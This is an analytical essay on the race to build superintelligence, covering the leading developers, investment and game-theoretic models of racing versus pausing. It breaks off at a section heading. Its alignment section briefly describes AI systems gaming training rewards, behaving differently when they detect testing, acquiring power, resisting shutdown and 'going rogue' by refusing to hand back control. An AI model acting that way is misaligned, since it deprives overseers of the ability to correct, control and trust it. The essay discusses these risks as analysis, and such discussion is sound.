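# The strategy and politics of building superintelligence, and whether a good outcome is reachable

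## Who is racing, and what a good outcome would require

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically and strategically relevant work. Nobody has built one, but several companies are trying to, and the United States government speaks of a contest with China. Many leading researchers have signed a public warning that AI could cause human extinction. The work continues anyway, partly for strategic reasons, since what each party does depends on what it expects the others to do, and partly because of politics inside each company and each state.

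### The players

Only a few developers are at the front. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the leading American models, Meta and SpaceXAI compete with them, and Alibaba is among the Chinese firms with flagship models. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted twelve new models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November 2026, and 44 since the start of the year. The lead keeps changing hands. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November on an independent index of model quality. OpenAI released its new flagship eight days after Anthropic's, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

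The developers' investors are often also their suppliers. Anthropic sold about $93.5 billion of shares in its stock-market debut in November. It also placed about $26 billion privately with AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners (FORSMILE, *今週のAIニュース9選*, 2026). Google therefore owns part of a competitor, and Nvidia owns part of a company that needs chips like the ones it sells. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, values the two leading start-ups at roughly $1.2 trillion each. He puts Anthropic's commitments to computing power at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion, in both cases more than ten times the company's current annual revenue. Either company would probably have to grow very fast to meet these commitments.

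It is less clear whether the American and Chinese governments are racing to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe an American narrative in which they already are. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AI that matches capable people at most cognitive tasks), and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. But the three scholars see little in China's public conduct that looks like a race to superintelligence. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which a government determined to win at all costs would be unlikely to do.

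AI development is faster than it was a year ago, and AI itself seems to be the main reason. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the gain to AI doing research work. The estimate is rough, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Outsiders cannot easily check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI says its AI agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though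 its staff still credit people with most of the key ideas (the Russian site iXBT gives the figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026)). Progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer. Mowshowitz reports, in *AI #196*, that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, which would be an extraordinary result if it holds up. AI is improving more slowly at work that requires judgment. When Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR, the organisation's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in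 AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal records that benchmards badly overstate what AI can do in messy real work. He disputes the pace of progress more than its direction, since OpenAI's own success rate on real research tasks has doubled since March.

### Games, and the people inside the players

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two courier firms in one town are each deciding whether their drivers should keep to the speed limit. The firms are the players, and a player's payoff is what it ends up with, which here is its weekly profit. If both firms keep to the limit, each earns £10,000. If only one speeds, it takes customers from the other and earns £13,000, while the other earns £5,000. If both speed, they split the customers as before but pay for more fuel and more crashes, so each earns £8,000.

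A best response is the choice that gives a player the most, given what the other player does. Here the best response is always to speed, which earns a firm 13 instead of 10 if the other firm doesn't speed, and 8 instead of 5 if it does. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The only equilibrium in this town is for both firms to speed, even though both would rather have 10 than 8. These numbers leave out the danger to pedestrians, who had no say in whether the vans speed. Economists call this kind of harm an externality.

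Suppose instead that customers dislike reckless drivers, so a firm that speeds alone earns 9 rather than 13. Each firm now does best by keeping to the limit if its rival does, but still does best by speeding if its rival speeds. There are then two equilibria, one safe and one dangerous, and which one the firms reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether developers face this situation or the earlier one. All sides use "race" to mean roughly the same thing, a competition in which arriving first is worth more than arriving second, so each party gains by going faster.

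So far this section has treated each firm as one person with one set of payoffs. Political economy looks at who gains, who loses and who decides. In the courier firm, the owner keeps the profit while the driver risks his life. In AI, a chip maker sells more when every developer hurries, whichever of them wins. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when he called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down, and that President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed. Huang may simply have thought Amodei was wrong, but his opinion also matches his firm's interest.

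In states, too, officials judge how much their country would lose by coming second, and they base that judgment partly on what interested parties tell them. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying behind the race narrative comes from the technology industry. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, people who profit from the race created some of the payoffs in the game between the superpowers. The people a mistake might harm have little say, since most of them live in neither the United States nor China and many are not yet born.

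### What alignment means

An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its operators intend. Developers cannot write that intention directly into the system. They train it partly by rewarding behaviour, but the reward is only a proxy for what they want, so a capable system may find unintended ways to earn it. Rendall and colleagues add that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so trainers can see what a system does without learning why. Current systems can also often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

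The danger is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend and nobody can stop it. More power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal could have reason to acquire them, and to resist anyone who tried to switch it off, even without malice.

None of this settles whether the operators' intentions are good. In the opening essay of a series on how to solve the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes an AI that has "gone rogue" from one that does harm its operators intended. In his example, a dictator puts an AI general in charge of his army, and the general invades a neighbouring country. If the dictator intended the invasion, the AI has not gone rogue, however terrible the result. It goes rogue if it ignores his instructions or refuses to hand the army back when he asks for it. Carlsmith applies the same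 reasoning to an AI that a doomsday cult builds to destroy the world, because that AI does what its makers wanted.

It is sometimes unclear whether a company intended its AI to behave a certain way. For example, the company's written rules might imply that the AI should lie in a situation the company never considered. Carlsmith answers that the dangerous cases are mostly clear. If the rules turned out to imply killing everybody, it would be obvious that the company hadn't intended that.

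Some writers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean AI that shares the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. Carlsmith calls that "complete alignment" and doubts that people need it to get the main benefits of superintelligence. The narrower meaning lets us ask separately whether an AI is obedient and whether it is good. Requiring obedience may also be unfair to the AI. Carlsmith thinks AI systems might have interests that matter morally, and he worries that his own work on controlling them could serve an injustice.

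### Four conditions for a good outcome

A good outcome therefore requires more than aligned AI. Humanity must keep control of AI, and no small group must use it to seize power. Institutions must keep serving people, and good values must survive any competition that follows.

The first condition can hold while any of the others fails. A failure of the second is the easiest to picture. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse orders, and rulers have to take that into account. A force of aligned machines would do what its operators intended, even if the operators were a junta. Carlsmith accepts that, under his definitions, a totalitarian regime could solve the alignment problem and use the result to do terrible things.

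The third condition can fail even if no person or AI acts maliciously. Companies might hand their management to AI because it manages better, and governments might do the same with administration, the courts and eventually the army. Every step could be voluntary and every system could follow its instructions. Researchers call the possible result gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces the human work they depended on. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour or taxes has less reason to listen to them. Carlsmith does not count voluntary handovers as loss of control, but says they can still be bad.

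As for the fourth, many groups might each have aligned AI, with power spread fairly widely among them. Some might spend their resources on their members' welfare, and others on growth and weapons. If the latter steadily gain ground, the values that prevail may be ones that few people held at the start. Rendall and colleagues argue similarly that when states build AI to extend their influence, those that do not put power first are likely to lose out to those that do, which could be catastrophic even if the AI is aligned.

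If the first condition fails, meeting the other three will usually achieve little. Carlsmith allows for exceptions, since a rogue AI might have better values than some human dictator, but nobody could sensibly plan on that. A bigger problem is that the conditions can conflict. A national project far ahead of all others might have time to be careful, which helps with the first condition, but it would also concentrate enormous power. Rendall and colleagues object to an American monopoly on superintelligence partly because it could empower dictators at home, and Carlsmith calls some top-down ways of stabilising the world "quite scary in their own right".

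### The pessimistic argument

The best-known case for expecting a bad outcome is mainly about the first condition. Its premises are simple:

1. Finishing first is worth a great deal. The winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, and whoever comes second might have to live with that.
2. Safety costs speed. A developer that tests for longer or holds a model back pays a safety tax, in time, money or performance.
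3. Rivals cannot trust one another. None can be sure that the others would keep a promise to slow down, and none can make them keep it.
4. So all of them take risks that none of them wants.

The last step needs more support. A developer gains by skimping on safety if the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the value it places on winning, exceeds the extra chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the harm catastrophe would do to it. This calculation leaves out everyone else's losses. In this sense, loss of control is a shared hazard, because it harms everyone and the party that raises the risk bears only part of the harm. But while the owner of a courier firm is unlikely to be hit by one of its vans, the head of an AI company would probably be harmed along with everyone else. That is a real reason for caution, and Carlsmith thinks it applies to most actors, including some who start out reckless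 but could come to understand the danger.

The danger of losing control may not be enough to stop the race. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative looked like defeat, much as some people in the Cold War preferred death to communist rule. Developers also disagree about how large the danger is. When there are enough of them, the least worried sets the level of risk for everyone, so one developer who underestimates the danger can put everyone at risk without meaning to be reckless. A 2020 survey found 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence, in 37 countries, and several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns.

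People who reject the argument usually dispute one of its premises. Some analysts expect espionage to erase any lead quickly, which would shrink the prize in the first premise. The safety tax might be small, or developers might lower it by sharing their methods. Rivals who do not trust each other can still make agreements if each can verify that the other is keeping its word, although it is unclear how much inspection states would accept.

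Anthropic's recent conduct fits the argument but does not prove it. Amodei was asking for pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than one could so that safety research and institutions keep up. Yet his own company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A company willing to slow down only if its rivals did too would behave this way, but so would one that was about to sell shares and could call for restraint without giving much up.

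## Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Many people who expect the race to continue think it works like the first courier town, where a firm does best by speeding whatever its rival does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because breaking out of it would be easy and the reward enormous. If he is right, trust would not help much, because a government would race even if it were certain its rival would stop. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes him and replies that once the danger of losing control is large enough, the two sides are in a different game, where each would rather stop if the other did.

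### Four games

Suppose two parties each choose to race or to pause. Each party faces four possible results: both pause, both race, it races alone, or it pauses alone. How it ranks them determines which game it is playing.

| Game | A party's ranking, best first | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | race alone, both pause, both race, pause alone | both race |
| Stag hunt | both pause, race alone, both race, pause alone | both pause; both race |
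| Deadlock | race alone, both race, both pause, pause alone | both race |
| Harmony | both pause, race alone, pause alone, both race | both pause |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in how each party ranks its two best outcomes. So the dispute is over whether a party would still want to race if it knew its rival had stopped. In deadlock, both parties prefer a race to a mutual pause, so they have no common interest in stopping. In harmony, pausing is best for each party whatever the other does, so they don't need to trust each other.

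Both parties racing is an equilibrium in three of the four games, so we can't infer which game companies are in from the fact that they are racing. Similarly, Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that developers call it a race and are going fast, but denies that going fast is clearly in their self-interest.

### How the risk of catastrophe changes the game

*Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace 2023), an essay for TIME, had already explained why AI might differ from an ordinary arms race, which one side can win by pulling ahead. In an AI race, the winner may be the AI itself. The August post turns this into a small model. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. If one side wins the race with an aligned AI, it gains W and the other side loses W. But whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it with probability q, in which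 case each side loses D. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Only the first superintelligence affects the outcome, because it can defeat or prevent any later one.

Each side's payoffs are then:

- both pause: 0
- race alone: (1 − q)W − qD
- both race: −qD, because the even chances of gaining and losing W cancel out
- pause alone: −(1 − q)W − qD

When 0 < q < 1, both sides racing is worse than both pausing, and pausing alone is worse still. The type of game then depends on whether racing alone is better than a mutual pause. It is better if (1 − q)W > qD, or equivalently if q < W/(W + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if q is below that threshold and a stag hunt if q is above it.

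The threshold depends only on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. It is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Hunter Ash, a writer quoted in the post, claims that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model the threshold is 50% only if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. The post calls the ninefold ratio conservative, since catastrophe here means a complete loss of human control and probably extinction. A commenter objects that winning might be at least as good as catastrophe is bad for someone who cares about the very long run, because the winner could direct the resources of the whole reachable universe. The commenter admits that few governments think in those terms.

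Here is an illustration with numbers that are not the post's own. Let W be 1 and D be 9, and let q be 15%, the risk that Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assign to a state that races. One side's payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −2.2 |
| Race | −0.5 | −1.35 |

A state that races alone has an 85% chance of gaining 1 and a 15% chance of losing 9, an average of −0.5. It would therefore pause if it were sure its rival would pause. If it expected its rival to race, it would race too, because racing would then average −1.35 and pausing −2.2. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, as in the second courier town.

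The model may make the race look more stable than it is, because it assumes that q is the same whether one side races or both do. A race between two hurried rivals may be more dangerous than one developer working alone. In the example, if the risk in a two-sided race rose above about 24%, each side would do better to pause even while the other raced, and the game would be harmony. A commenter suggests that the game could also become harmony if a misaligned AI built by the loser might cause a catastrophe too.

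### How much trust a pause needs

Two states may fail to pause even when pausing together is an equilibrium. In the example, a state that pauses gets −2.2 if its rival races, so it should pause only if it is at least 63% sure that the rival will too. In general, the required confidence is (1 − q)W/(qD), which falls quickly as the danger grows. The prospects of a pause can therefore vary widely from one stag hunt to another. At a risk of 11%, just above the threshold, a state would need to be 90% sure that its rival will pause, but at 30% it would need to be only 26% sure.

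Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states need relatively little trust to cooperate. They call the situation a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, and start from the same premises as people who want to race. These are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. If so, a rival would see the project as a mortal threat and might attack before it was finished. An AI able to overpower any foreign army could also overpower the state that built it, if that state lost control. And the few people in charge of the AI could overpower everyone else at home. A state that cared about its survival and its constitution would therefore prefer a mutual pause to racing alone.

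Katzke and Futerman make clear that the argument does not apply to someone who wants to race for commercial reasons, or who expects AI to bring only a gradual military edge. The paper's payoff table also appears to contain an error. It gives each side 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a side that cooperates alone gets 2 and one that defects alone gets 0. Those payoffs would make the game harmony, in which each side does better by cooperating whatever the other does. The accompanying text describes a stag hunt, so the last two figures are probably the wrong way round. With them swapped, cooperating would be the better choice for a state that thought its rival more than about 11% likely to cooperate.

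The same paper gives another, much less encouraging example, in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the risk of losing control at 10%. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one instead, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. It builds, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. This is still a stag hunt, since the United States would have no reason to build if China were certain to stop, but fear of a rival has raised the required confidence from 11% to 90%.

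That fear is central to Ash's argument. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, and the threat of retaliation deters both sides from firing. With superintelligence, Ash writes, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." If a rival secretly builds an aligned one, a state that kept its promise to pause has no way to hit back. The August post correctly answers that how bad losing would be doesn't affect the threshold, because a state can't lose to a rival that has paused. But it does affect how much trust a state needs, so the post doesn't fully answer the objection. In the example above, losing was as bad as winning was good. If it were three times as bad, the required confidence would rise from 63% to 77%, and if it were as bad as extinction, to 89%. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considers states that would prefer shared ruin to losing their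 sovereignty. Such states would need more than 89% confidence.

So Ash has not shown that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but he has shown why a state could not wait until afterwards to find out whether its rival had cheated. The state would need good evidence in advance, so verification is crucial.

His argument also makes beliefs about the rival more important. In a prisoner's dilemma the United States would race whether or not it thought China was racing, but in a stag hunt a false belief that China is racing could start a race that neither side wanted. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China's public conduct looks little like a race to superintelligence, the American narrative that China is racing could be having that effect.

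### Building slowly instead of never

The August model gives a mutual pause a value of 0, which assumes the world loses nothing by never building superintelligence. But an aligned superintelligence might cure diseases and make everyone richer. Suppose going without it costs each side 0.5. The risk threshold then rises from 10% to 15%, so a state that puts the risk at 15% would lose nothing on average by racing alone. If the loss is 2, both sides prefer a race (−1.35) to a permanent pause (−2). The game is then a deadlock, and they would not agree to stop forever even if they trusted each other completely.

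This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but most proposals for restraint call for going more slowly. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, assumes that one of two countries will certainly build artificial general intelligence. Each country chooses either a normal pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to build it gets a payoff A, and the second gets a smaller but still positive payoff B. If either country accelerates, both lose c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of finishing first.

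Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x, for an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is a stag hunt, which the RAND researchers call a coordination game. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter, accelerating alone gains a country 2, so both can keep to the normal pace if they expect each to lose more than 2 from acceleration. The model gives much the same result as the August post without assuming that anyone gives up AI. It also suggests that improving the position of whoever comes second would weaken the race.

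Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until one succeeds, with both earning money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Repetition can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each country can threaten to accelerate for good if the other does. The threat works if success in any one round is unlikely and both countries earn more in the meantime when both go slowly than when both accelerate. It weakens as success approaches, because fewer rounds remain in which to punish cheating. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that only one round may count. When countries overfish, they can see stocks collapse and retaliate next season, but a lead in AI is largely invisible to rivals and could be permanent. On this view, AI remains a prisoner's dilemma as long as both sides believe they can race and win. The post accepts, however, that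 the game shifts towards a stag hunt if racers expect to lose control of what they build.

Neither the August post nor the RAND report looks closely at what happens when one side is ahead. Roussel and colleagues do. Four variables matter in their model: the gap in capability between a frontrunner and a laggard, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence (as a multiple of the value of a safe win), and uncertainty about the technology. A state that pauses takes every precaution and can still win, only more slowly. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The model produces four "strategic worlds":

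- **Safe Harmony.** Catastrophe would be so costly that both sides pause.
- **Trust.** Both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will race.
- **Preemption.** Both race, because each fears a rival's victory more than catastrophe. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- **Subversion.** The frontrunner pauses, since it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only chance.

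The paper shows the boundaries between these worlds only as graphs, but approximate numbers can be calculated from its formulas. The boundaries depend on the ratio of the harm from a catastrophe to the value of a safe win. Two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty are in Preemption if this ratio is below about 1.6, in Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. If uncertainty doubles, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because luck plays a larger part in who wins and cutting corners gives less of an advantage. If uncertainty is low but the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning at equal speed, the rivals are in Subversion at ratios between about 1.4 and 3.6. At a ratio of 2, two equal rivals could agree to pause, but the laggard in the unequal pair would keep racing even if it knew the frontrunner had stopped. A large lead might therefore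 make the leader more careful without making a mutual pause any easier.

The 15% figure has only indirect support. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disastrous outcome. Those researchers were predicting how advanced AI would turn out. They weren't asked how much riskier it would be for a particular state to race than to pause, which is the figure the model requires.

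A pause could also become harder to keep as it succeeds. Safety research might gradually reduce the risk, and once q fell below W/(W + D), each side would again be tempted to race alone. Roussel and colleagues similarly expect that, if states can reconsider over time, pausing will be rational only until further safety is worth less than getting ahead of the rival. Racing would be less dangerous by then but still not safe, since in the example the temptation returns at a risk of just under 10%.

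### Whose estimates, and whose payoffs

In all these models, both sides have the same estimate of the danger. Suppose instead that one side puts the risk at 15% and the other at 5%, with W still 1 and D still 9. The optimist expects to gain 0.5 by racing alone, so it races whatever the other side does. The worried side knows this and races too, although by its own estimate it would be better off if both stopped. A stag hunt needs two worried players, and each has to know that the other is worried. Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation depends on a shared assessment of the risk, and that their results could change if countries saw the risk differently.

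People also tend to think their own project is the safe one. Grace describes the fear that if a careful laboratory pauses, a reckless one will take its place. Suppose each side puts the risk from its own AI at 8% and from its rival's at 30%. Each then expects to gain by racing alone, so neither will stop. Both could be well informed about the general danger and disagree only about who is more careful.

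The August post argues that the leaders of most Western companies are worried enough about catastrophe to make the race a stag hunt. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is "probably non-negligible". These statements are weaker evidence than the post suggests. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a leader who puts the risk at 10% would have to be certain that his rivals would stop. "Not zero" is enough only for someone who thinks catastrophe is vastly worse than that. Having several rivals also makes a pause harder. If a company needed to be 63% sure that all five of its competitors would pause, and each was independently 90% likely to, the chance that all five would is only 59%.

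Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing opinion polls, open letters by researchers, and the international summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. This shows that the subject has reached governments, but a state gives up much less by signing a declaration than by pausing. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on their paper, concedes that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the downsides, judging by their investment and rhetoric.

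Leaders may also have different payoffs from their countries. Katzke and Futerman treat the concentration of power at home as a reason for a state not to race, but the person who would hold that power might see it as a reason to go ahead. Suppose winning is worth 3 to a president and 1 to the country, while catastrophe is worth -9 to both. If the rival stopped, the president would still want to race at any risk of catastrophe below 25%, but the public would want to only if the risk was below 10%. At a risk of 15%, they would disagree. Elections can have a similar effect even on leaders who don't want more power. Roussel and colleagues point out that a government that must face the voters every four years may neglect the country's long-term interest.

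Another private motive is the hope of a much longer life. A commenter on the August post notes that, for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A sixty-year-old who thinks this way might lose only a few decades in a catastrophe and gain centuries if things went well. The post's author doubts that government officials are considering life extension, but thinks the heads of AI companies might be. This hope gives leaders more reason to hurry than to come first, because medicine developed by a rival's superintelligence could save them too. Two leaders who shared it could trust each other completely and still prefer racing to a long pause, which would put them in deadlock even if their countries were in a stag hunt.

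## How much finishing first is worth

In the August post's example, a state would rather stop than race alone once the risk reaches 10%. Halving the value of winning would lower that threshold to about 5%. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. People who want to race usually assume the winner gets nearly everything.

They expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough technological or other advantages to achieve "complete world domination". A commercial lead falls well short of this, because a company with the best model may earn more than its rivals without being able to make them do anything. A military lead can fall short too. The United States has far stronger forces than North Korea but still has to worry about North Korea's nuclear weapons. A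 large lead also may not last, as when the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for just four years.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count only a contest for a decisive advantage as a race. There is no race to a particular GDP, they point out, because an economy has no finish line. Losing would also be much less frightening if the loser could catch up later. (Both philosophers went on to write the paper with Rendall, so the two papers are not independent.)

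The case for expecting such an advantage starts with a developer only a few months ahead. Its AI takes over AI research, which turns the small lead into a large gap in capability. The better AI then produces better weapons and faster economic growth, and its owner becomes dominant before anyone can catch up.

### How months could become years

Suppose a developer is seven months ahead of its rival when its AI starts to speed up its research. The rival will have equally good AI seven months later, so the lead in months need not grow, but the leader gets more done in those months. If research goes twice as fast, a seven-month lead equals 14 months of progress at the old pace, and if it goes ten times as fast, nearly six years.

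Some researchers think AI could speed up technological progress tenfold. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think a century's worth of progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling up without an agreement to slow down. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. If each generation of AI quickly built a better one, the leader might have superintelligence while its rival had something much closer to today's AI.

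METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that the process has begun, but we can't tell from it whether the speed will keep rising. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner on diminishing returns, which make advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. Nobody knows whether AI will find more efficient training methods fast enough to make up for this.

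The leader has an advantage only if it controls the AI. An intelligence explosion is the fastest way to get far ahead, but it is also one of the most likely ways to lose control, because it would leave little time to check that each new system was safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that even if an explosion is likely, it may not give any country a decisive advantage.

### How far the followers trail

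So far, followers have stayed fairly close. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, and never by more than 14. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months.

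The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives it as six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. But Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Business Today (2026) gives the Index's figure for March as 2.7%.

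A follower can be only a few months behind the leader and still score much lower. Epoch's four-month lag corresponds to an average gap of 8 points on its index. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The four-month and seven-month figures can differ because a follower may match a model from a few months ago just as the leader releases a much better one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index. In June the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

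These measurements are good evidence that a lead in ordinary AI is hard to keep. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, partly because followers can learn from the models that leaders release, for example by training their own systems on those models' answers (called distillation). Followers couldn't learn this way from an AI that a developer kept for its own research, and comparisons of public models wouldn't show that developer's true lead. A steady lag of four months could also matter much more if research sped up.

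How much finishing first is worth depends on how far ahead a developer has to be to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. An AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, in which case no single breakthrough would win the race.

A rival could also steal the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of security on which only the highest level can withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. AI companies are probably at level two or three, and they could not reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes. The thief would not always catch up, because it would still need skilled staff and enough chips to use the model. AI might also improve its owner's defences. For now, though, the companies lack the security that a plan to win by staying ahead requires.

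### Turning better AI into power

Nuclear weapons are the main reason one great power can't dictate to another. The boldest claim for superintelligence is that it could remove this obstacle by finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by designing a missile defence that let nothing through. The leader might never have to attack, because it could dictate to rivals once they knew they couldn't retaliate.

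But designing a weapon is much quicker than building thousands of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on a 2023 paper by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and progress in robotics is too slow for AI to produce them quickly. Armies also have to buy new weapons and learn to use them. AI might eventually speed up factories too, but the leader would have to keep its advantage in the meantime.

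James Fearon, whose essay appears in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks nuclear deterrence would probably survive. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that nuclear states could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. An attacker would need to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all, and on average two would survive.

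A superintelligence might find a way to defeat nuclear deterrence that people can't imagine. Rendall and colleagues compare humans speculating about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This possibility is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would hold. But a leading state planning a first strike would have to risk its own cities on a system that nobody had tested in a nuclear war.

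An essay for the Lowy Institute argues that nuclear deterrence won't stop a race in which the winner takes all. This may be true, but if deterrence still protects the loser afterwards, the winner doesn't take all. Governments may not trust deterrence to protect them, though, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quicker to launch in a crisis.

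### Who gains from a new technology

A country might instead hope to dominate through economic growth. Ding's work on earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that being first to invent one matters less than spreading it through the economy. Suppose AI raises output by 10% at every firm that uses it. A country that gets AI seven months early but adopts it slowly, reaching only a fifth of its economy, gains 2%, while one that starts later but reaches three-fifths gains 6%.

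China's leaders seem to think about AI in this way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an article by the country's main economic planning body that compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. AI+, the national plan for putting AI to work across industry, does not mention artificial general intelligence. In another Lowy Institute essay, a writer who believes in superintelligence but not in a decisive advantage says China and the United States should be trying to "win the AI future", a contest with no clear end.

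History may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread. Factories needed engineers and managers to adopt electricity, but AI that could do their work might spread much faster than earlier technologies, and it might also invent newer ones. Firms would still have to trust it, though, and someone would still have to build the machines. Ding's argument is therefore strongest for the first years of advanced AI, which is when a lead of a few months would have to prove decisive.

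### The case against racing

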